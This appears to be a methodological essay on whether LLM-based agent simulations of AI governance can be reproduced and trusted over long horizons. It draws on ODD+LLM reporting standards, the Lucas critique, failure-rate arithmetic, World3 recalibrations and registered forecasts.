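Outside events can make a simulation harder to repeat. Akkil and colleagues can switch off the live news and weather in Emergence World so that every run has the same surroundings.

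*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated key GovSim experiments at the University of Amsterdam and confirmed that large models sustained the shared resource better than small ones. It also tested groups of different models and instructions in Japanese. This is a good test of the findings, but it could miss an error in code that both studies used.

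A stronger check is to rebuild the study in a second framework from its written description. Zhang and colleagues did something similar within one platform by building ten classic agent-based models twice, once with the original rules and once with language models. The agents in both versions had the same information and possible actions, so any difference in results should come from how the agents decide or from chance.

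### ODD and ODD+LLM

A rebuilt simulation can only be as accurate as the description it is based on. Since 2006, many modellers have used a template called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) to describe agent-based models fully enough for others to rebuild them. YuLan-OneSim generates ODD descriptions automatically. But ODD predates language-model agents and has no place for the exact prompt or for how a program turns a reply into an action.

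Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, show that missing one instruction can substantially change a simulation's results. They rebuilt a published version of the naming game, with 24 agents and a choice of two letters, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the original models. The original instructs the model to act as an outside observer and predict what a player will choose. With that instruction, seven of 20 runs settled on the letter M. A programmer who overlooked the instruction would probably address the model as a player. When Downes and colleagues did this, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast.

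Six other changes, such as reversing the order of the game history, produced results between 30 and 55 per cent. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that 20 runs could miss real effects of this size. Telling 35 per cent from 55 per cent would take more than 90 runs per version.

Their reporting standard adds five parts to ODD. Researchers describe the agents' memory, tools and possible actions, give the exact text of the personas, name the model version and settings, document each point at which the program calls the model, and explain how they validated the results, including the number of runs. For each call, they report the order of the prompt, how the program reads the reply and what happens if the reply is unreadable. In Ye and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, the program counted a reply as a betrayal if it was still unreadable after one retry. A format that produced more unreadable replies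 would therefore have seemed to make agents more selfish.

Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that 77 per cent of the details about building prompts and reading replies were not fully specified. No paper fully specified its main call to the model, and 37 per cent did not state the number of runs. GovSim left 20 choices open. Papers that drew policy conclusions arguably need the most scrutiny, but they described their calls less fully than papers about mechanisms, with an average score of 0.72 out of 2 compared with 1.00. These figures are rough because one person did all the scoring. Nobody has yet shown that the new standard leads to better rebuilds.

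Publishing configuration files and complete logs would help too. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends including the evaluation metrics in the configuration file, since the value of a result depends on how researchers interpret it. Even with these files, researchers cannot rerun the original model once its provider has changed or withdrawn it, so a study meant to inform rules for ten years should include at least one model whose weights the researchers can keep.

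### Sensitivity that is real

Defenders of these simulations can reply that real institutions are also sensitive to small changes, so a simulation in which wording never mattered would be a poor model of a real vote. Before the 2016 referendum on Britain's EU membership, the Electoral Commission recommended rewording the question because the draft could have favoured remaining. Rehm's agents likewise approved a removal law far more often when the ballot named no victim and the removal came later.

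Whether a given sensitivity is an error depends on what the agent represents. A human purchasing clerk does not start cheating because the job description is formatted as a list, so the 75-point fall would be a fault in an agent that simulates the clerk. If the simulation is meant to represent an AI purchasing agent, the fall would be a useful result, and a company that writes its agents' instructions as lists would need to know about it. A regulator has a harder problem because thousands of companies will write instructions in different ways. It would need to test the formats companies use and look at the worst result as well as the average.

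The reply can also become an excuse, since researchers can call any awkward effect realistic after they find it. Ye and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 19.3 points more when the instructions described the choices in moral terms. They treat the description of the game as a realistic influence because people respond to framing too. That is reasonable, but another team could have treated the description as a mere detail. Researchers should therefore classify each change before they see the results. In doubtful cases, they could show both versions to a few hundred people to see whether their choices change too.

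## Whether a short run can inform decisions about years

A finding about continuous monitoring might hold under every change of persona format, turn order and language model, but if it comes from a run that covered 15 days, it may not help a regulator who has to choose a strategy for ten years. People who modelled groundwater, cities and national economies faced the same gap long before language models existed, and some came to doubt that anyone could close it.

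### Groundwater and open systems

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. For example, someone who promises to stay at home if it rains may mean it and still go out because of a death in the family. The promise left out a circumstance that mattered. Models of nature always leave some out too, because natural systems are open, meaning that factors the modeller has not measured or thought of can change the result.

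A model's agreement with existing data does not show that its long-term forecasts are reliable. Quite different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel each other out unnoticed. Modellers often fit a model to one part of the data and test it on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually fails this test and the modellers then adjust it until it passes, so the second part of the data only serves for more calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". A small error in an input may also have no visible effect over the years with data but cause large errors in a much longer forecast. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' forecasts with later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. Modellers had tuned several of them on records too short to show the system's normal range, and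 a fifteen-day run of an artificial town is also a short record.

If this argument were a reason to ignore models, it would also be a reason to ignore every scientific theory, since none could pass the same test. Oreskes and colleagues accept that evidence can confirm a model by degrees, and more strongly when the evidence is varied. They recommend using models to explore "what if" questions, to find out which data to collect next, and above all to challenge what people already believe. They object partly to the word "validation". Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Defining a valid model as one that is good enough for a stated use sets a lower standard than truth, but Oreskes and colleagues fairly object that somebody still has to decide what is good enough.

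### The model city

In *Models and Techniques for Urban Planning*, Douglass Lee compared the appeal of a mathematical model of a city to that of a wind tunnel, because planners could test a policy before building anything. By 1973, in "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", Lee had concluded that the big urban models had achieved essentially none of their goals. They needed too much data and were too complicated for their intended users. San Francisco spent $500,000 on one and effectively abandoned it because it cost too much to run. For each purpose modellers offered, Lee thought there was either a cheaper way to achieve it or a more useful question to ask.

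Urban modelling had recovered twenty years later, with firmer theoretical foundations and several models in practical use, though most planners still could not work with them. Builders of AI governance platforms have an advantage over the planners of the 1960s because AI agents can log every action they take. But these logs cannot show how a regulator will behave after a budget cut, and a platform with many language models is harder to understand than the models Lee criticized. Lee's challenge is still worth putting to anyone who proposes a ten-year platform, since some problems, such as inspectors falling behind a growing fleet, need only one line of arithmetic.

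### People who respond to the policy

The most damaging objection to governance simulations comes from economics. By the 1970s, large statistical models of the economy could forecast the next few quarters fairly well. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted this but argued that it was no evidence that the models could compare policies. Their equations described how people behaved under the existing policy. People act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behavior that the equations describe.

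Lucas's example is inflation. A supplier sees the price of its own goods rise but cannot tell at once whether customers want more of them or all prices are going up. If prices rise faster than suppliers expected, they produce more. In simplified form,

$$\text{output} - \text{normal output} = k\,(\text{inflation} - \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the inflation rate that people have come to expect and $k$ measures how strongly suppliers respond. As long as $\pi$ stays at 2 per cent, the data show a reliable pattern in which each extra point of inflation brings $k$ more output. A government that read this pattern as a law of nature might raise inflation to 6 per cent for good and expect a permanent gain of $4k$. Once people expected 6 per cent, the gain would be zero. Even $k$ is not fixed, because suppliers respond less to price rises when the general price level is volatile.

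A model of AI agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a company's logs show that 2 per cent of its agents break a spending rule under yearly inspection. A model fitted to those logs may predict next month's violations very well, but it is a poor guide to violations under continuous monitoring, because the people who configure the agents wrote their instructions expecting yearly inspections.

Lucas also explains why forecasts can be good in the short run but useless in the long run. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct recent errors, which worked well for the next quarter. But if the equations drift and each correction lasts only until the next one, uncertainty grows without limit as forecasts extend further ahead.

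As a solution, Lucas suggests modelling behaviour as dependent on the policy rule and estimating that dependence from how people responded to earlier rules. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* turns this idea into a procedure, letting people's expectations adjust in two existing models of the American economy. Running real AI agents is another partial solution. The agents read the new rule and react to it afresh, so the researcher does not have to assume that old habits continue. However, the simulation uses today's agents and leaves out the managers who would rewrite their instructions.

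How much behaviour shifts is also an empirical question. Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and some rules for AI agents may change very little beyond what they target.

Lucas's solution works only for rules that people know about and understand. If a regulator decides case by case, people cannot learn what to expect, so a modeller cannot predict how they will respond. That favours strategies with written triggers over official discretion, at least for anyone who wants to simulate them first.

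### The arithmetic of time

Suppose that nobody adapts and nothing changes. If the chance of a serious failure is $p$ each day, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ days is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a strategy has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each day, its chance of failing is 1.5 per cent over 15 days, 31 per cent over a year and 97 per cent over ten years. It would therefore pass a 15-day test more than 98 times in 100, even though it will almost certainly fail within the decade.

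At 95 per cent confidence, a 15-day run without a failure is compatible with a daily failure rate of up to about 18 per cent. At that rate, half of all runs would fail within four days. To show with the same confidence that a strategy has at most a 10 per cent chance of serious failure in ten years, a researcher would need about 284 years of running time without one. About 6,900 towns running in parallel for 15 days each would provide that total, at a cost of some $10 million if each town costs $1,500.

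But adding up short runs works only if day 3,000 is like day 3. In reality, companies replace the models, the agents gain new abilities and access, and their memories fill up. If $h_t$ is the chance of failure on day $t$, and these daily chances are small, the chance of failure over the whole period is roughly

$$1 - \exp\left(-\sum_t h_t\right)$$

The table starts from a daily chance of 0.001 per cent and shows how much depends on what happens to it later.

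| Daily chance of failure | First 15 days | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.015% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Halves every year | 0.015% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Doubles every year | 0.015% | 0.4% | 98% |

No test in the first year, however large, could distinguish these three cases. Each model replacement also adds risk all at once. If a company replaces its model twice a year and each new one has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss, the company has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one such model in ten years. A 15-day run normally includes no replacement.

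Short runs are much better at ruling strategies out than at showing that they will work for years. A strategy that ends in disaster on day four in most runs can be rejected without a ten-year test. Akkil and colleagues think that researchers could also learn to predict long-term outcomes from short records, because their towns diverged within the first week. That is worth trying, but researchers would first need long runs to check the predictions against, and one week is nearly half of a 15-day experiment.

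### World3 after fifty years

Few simulations are old enough for anyone to have checked them over decades. The best-known exception is World3, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome and presented in *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. This system dynamics model simulates the world's population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100. In its standard run, growth continues until resources run short, and then industry, food production and population decline steeply. The team published 12 scenarios and insisted that they illustrated how the system behaves and were not predictions.

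Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four scenarios with real data on ten variables and found that most of the model's values were within 20 per cent of the data. The table shows how each scenario ends and how many variables it fit most closely, with ties counted for each tied scenario.

| Scenario | How it ends | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse as resources run short | 4 |
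| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very rapid technical progress | Moderate decline | 7 |
| Technical progress and new social priorities | Stable population and high welfare | 3 |

One of the two best-fitting scenarios leads to a collapse and the other does not. In a summary for the Club of Rome, Herrington explains that the data could not distinguish between them because they barely diverge before 2020. Three decades of close agreement with the data therefore did not settle whether a collapse was coming, which was the question most readers of the book cared about.

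The agreement is also less impressive than it looks. Herrington used the 2004 version of the model, which its builders had recalibrated in the early 1990s, so the comparison did not test the version they published in 1972. Herrington also rescaled several data series to match the model's values around 1990 or 2000, because their units or definitions differed. The model matched rates of change much less closely than levels. In all four scenarios, its figure for food per person was within 15 per cent of the real one, but was moving in the opposite direction at the end of the comparison.

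*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) used a computer search to find better parameter values. The overall error fell by 18 per cent, but the error for human welfare doubled. The search raised the average lifetime of industrial equipment from 2 years to 15 and the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. It also set labour-force participation at 102 per cent. These values are signs of the forced fit that Oreskes and colleagues described. The two comparisons also differ on which scenario fits best, since Nebel and colleagues found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the one with twice the resources.

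The recalibrated World3 model showed a collapse beginning between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn that the timing is unreliable. They also draw no conclusions about what follows the turning point, because the model keeps the relationships between its variables constant and a real collapse would change them.

Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, compared the recalibrated run with world vehicle production. The run had industrial output slumping in 2025 or earlier, but vehicle production had not slumped. Warm then raised the model's initial stock of resources from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion tonnes, which moved the peak to about the present, but admits that vehicle production so far cannot show which of three values for the stock is best. By Warm's account, industrial output peaked in 2010 in the original standard run and in about 2018 in a version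 published three years later. If modellers can move the peak whenever it does not occur when predicted, its date carries very little information, though growth may still end for the reasons in the book.

Decades of agreement with data rule out models that would have gone badly wrong in that time, and give some support to the relationships that were active during it. This is some reason to trust World3's account of growth, but not its account of collapse, because the world has not yet gone through one. *Understanding Global Systems Today*, which calibrated the model to data from 1995 to 2012, did not assess overshoot because accurate data on physical limits do not exist. A stricter test would compare World3 with a simple extrapolation of past growth, which might match several of the series about as well. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) points out that scholars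 have concentrated on the model's accuracy and paid less attention to the values built into its scenarios, which data cannot confirm.

A governance platform would have the same difficulty. Ten years in which AI agents caused only minor harm could confirm its model of minor harm without testing its model of disasters.

### Wrong levels and the right order

As with test awareness, a model can get the amount of harm wrong and still pick the better strategy. If $Y(A)$ is the true harm under strategy $A$ and the model's figure is

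$$M(A) = a + b\,Y(A)$$

with the same $a$ and the same positive $b$ for every strategy, the order is always correct.

The order can change when the model leaves out a response that affects one strategy more than another. The economist Robert Solow and others made this kind of complaint about World3. It has no prices, so scarcity in the model cannot push firms towards substitutes. In AI governance the obvious candidate is evasion. Suppose a model covers 1,000 AI agents and predicts that 2 per cent will break a rule each year under strict requirements and 5 per cent under light ones, or 20 offenders against 50. These rates are exactly right for agents that the rules cover, but firms can restructure some agents so that the strict requirements no longer apply, and 15 per cent of those agents misbehave. Nobody bothers to escape the light requirements. If a share $e$ of the agents escapes, the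 number of offenders under the strict strategy is

$$1000\,[0.02(1-e) + 0.15e] = 20 + 130e$$

This exceeds the 50 offenders under the light strategy once more than 23 per cent of the agents have escaped, and reaches 72 when 40 per cent have escaped.

Short tests are particularly misleading because evasion takes time to spread. If no agents escape in the first year and another 10 per cent of the fleet escapes in each later year, the strict strategy has 20 offenders in year one, 33 in year two and 46 in year three. It would look better than the light strategy in every year of a three-year trial. In year four it has 59 offenders, and by the end of year six its total has overtaken that of the light strategy, at 315 to 300. Repeating the three-year trial a thousand times would make people more confident in the strict strategy without revealing that it does worse over six years.

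A modeller cannot include every response, but can list those left out and calculate how large each would have to be to reverse the ranking. If the ranking would reverse when firms avoided a rule for 23 per cent of their agents, a lawyer or an auditor may be able to judge whether firms could do that, even if nobody can predict the exact share.

### Backtests and registered forecasts

Researchers can check whether a platform ranks strategies correctly by backtesting it on past rule changes. They give the platform only what people knew before a change, run it with and without the change, and compare the predicted effect with what happened. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, would be a reasonable case. Researchers should choose their cases before running anything and include rules that failed. They should also compare the platform's predictions with a simple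 guess, such as that nothing will change.

Backtests suit models made of formulas, though even there the builder knows the outcome and may unintentionally choose formulas that lead to it. The problem is much worse with language models. An agent playing a compliance officer in 2018 has read about the consent pop-ups that spread across the web, and may install them because it remembers them. The backtest would then look like a successful prediction. Telling the agent to forget the outcome does not work well, and it may recognise a famous law even under an invented name. Researchers could use an older model whose training ended before the events being tested, but they would learn little about the model they plan to use.

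The better remedy is to publish predictions of changes before they happen. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI systems offer a good opportunity, since they will apply to some types of system eight months before others. Before the first duties start in December 2027, a research group could register a forecast of how many companies will claim an exemption, how many will split a system to stay below a threshold, and how these numbers will differ between the two groups of systems during those eight months. The registered forecast should give a range and a data source for each quantity, and include the frozen code, prompts and model version.

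Registration also settles arguments about what a model predicted. Herrington notes that *The Limits to Growth* did not forecast the exhaustion of resources by 1990, though critics claimed for decades that it had. Researchers may repair their platform after a failed forecast, but the repaired version should start a new record with its own forecasts. Otherwise they can keep adjusting it indefinitely, as users of World3 have done with the peak.

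One correct prediction is weak evidence that a platform can predict which strategy will do better. If it compares two strategies in each of ten separate cases, guessing would get at least seven right 17 per cent of the time and at least nine right about 1 per cent of the time. Some cases are too easy, because anyone could predict them from the rule of thumb that more enforcement means fewer violations. Cases are more informative when the platform's prediction differs from the one the rule of thumb would give.

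Checking a registered forecast still takes as long as the period it covers. Researchers can shorten the wait by registering the platform's predictions for three months, one year and two years into a ten-year forecast. In the evasion example, an annual count of offenders would make the strict strategy look successful for three years. A forecast of how many agents would leave the rule's scope could fail in the second year, when 10 per cent had left and the model had predicted none. The regulator would then have two years to close the gap in the rule before the strict strategy became the worse choice.
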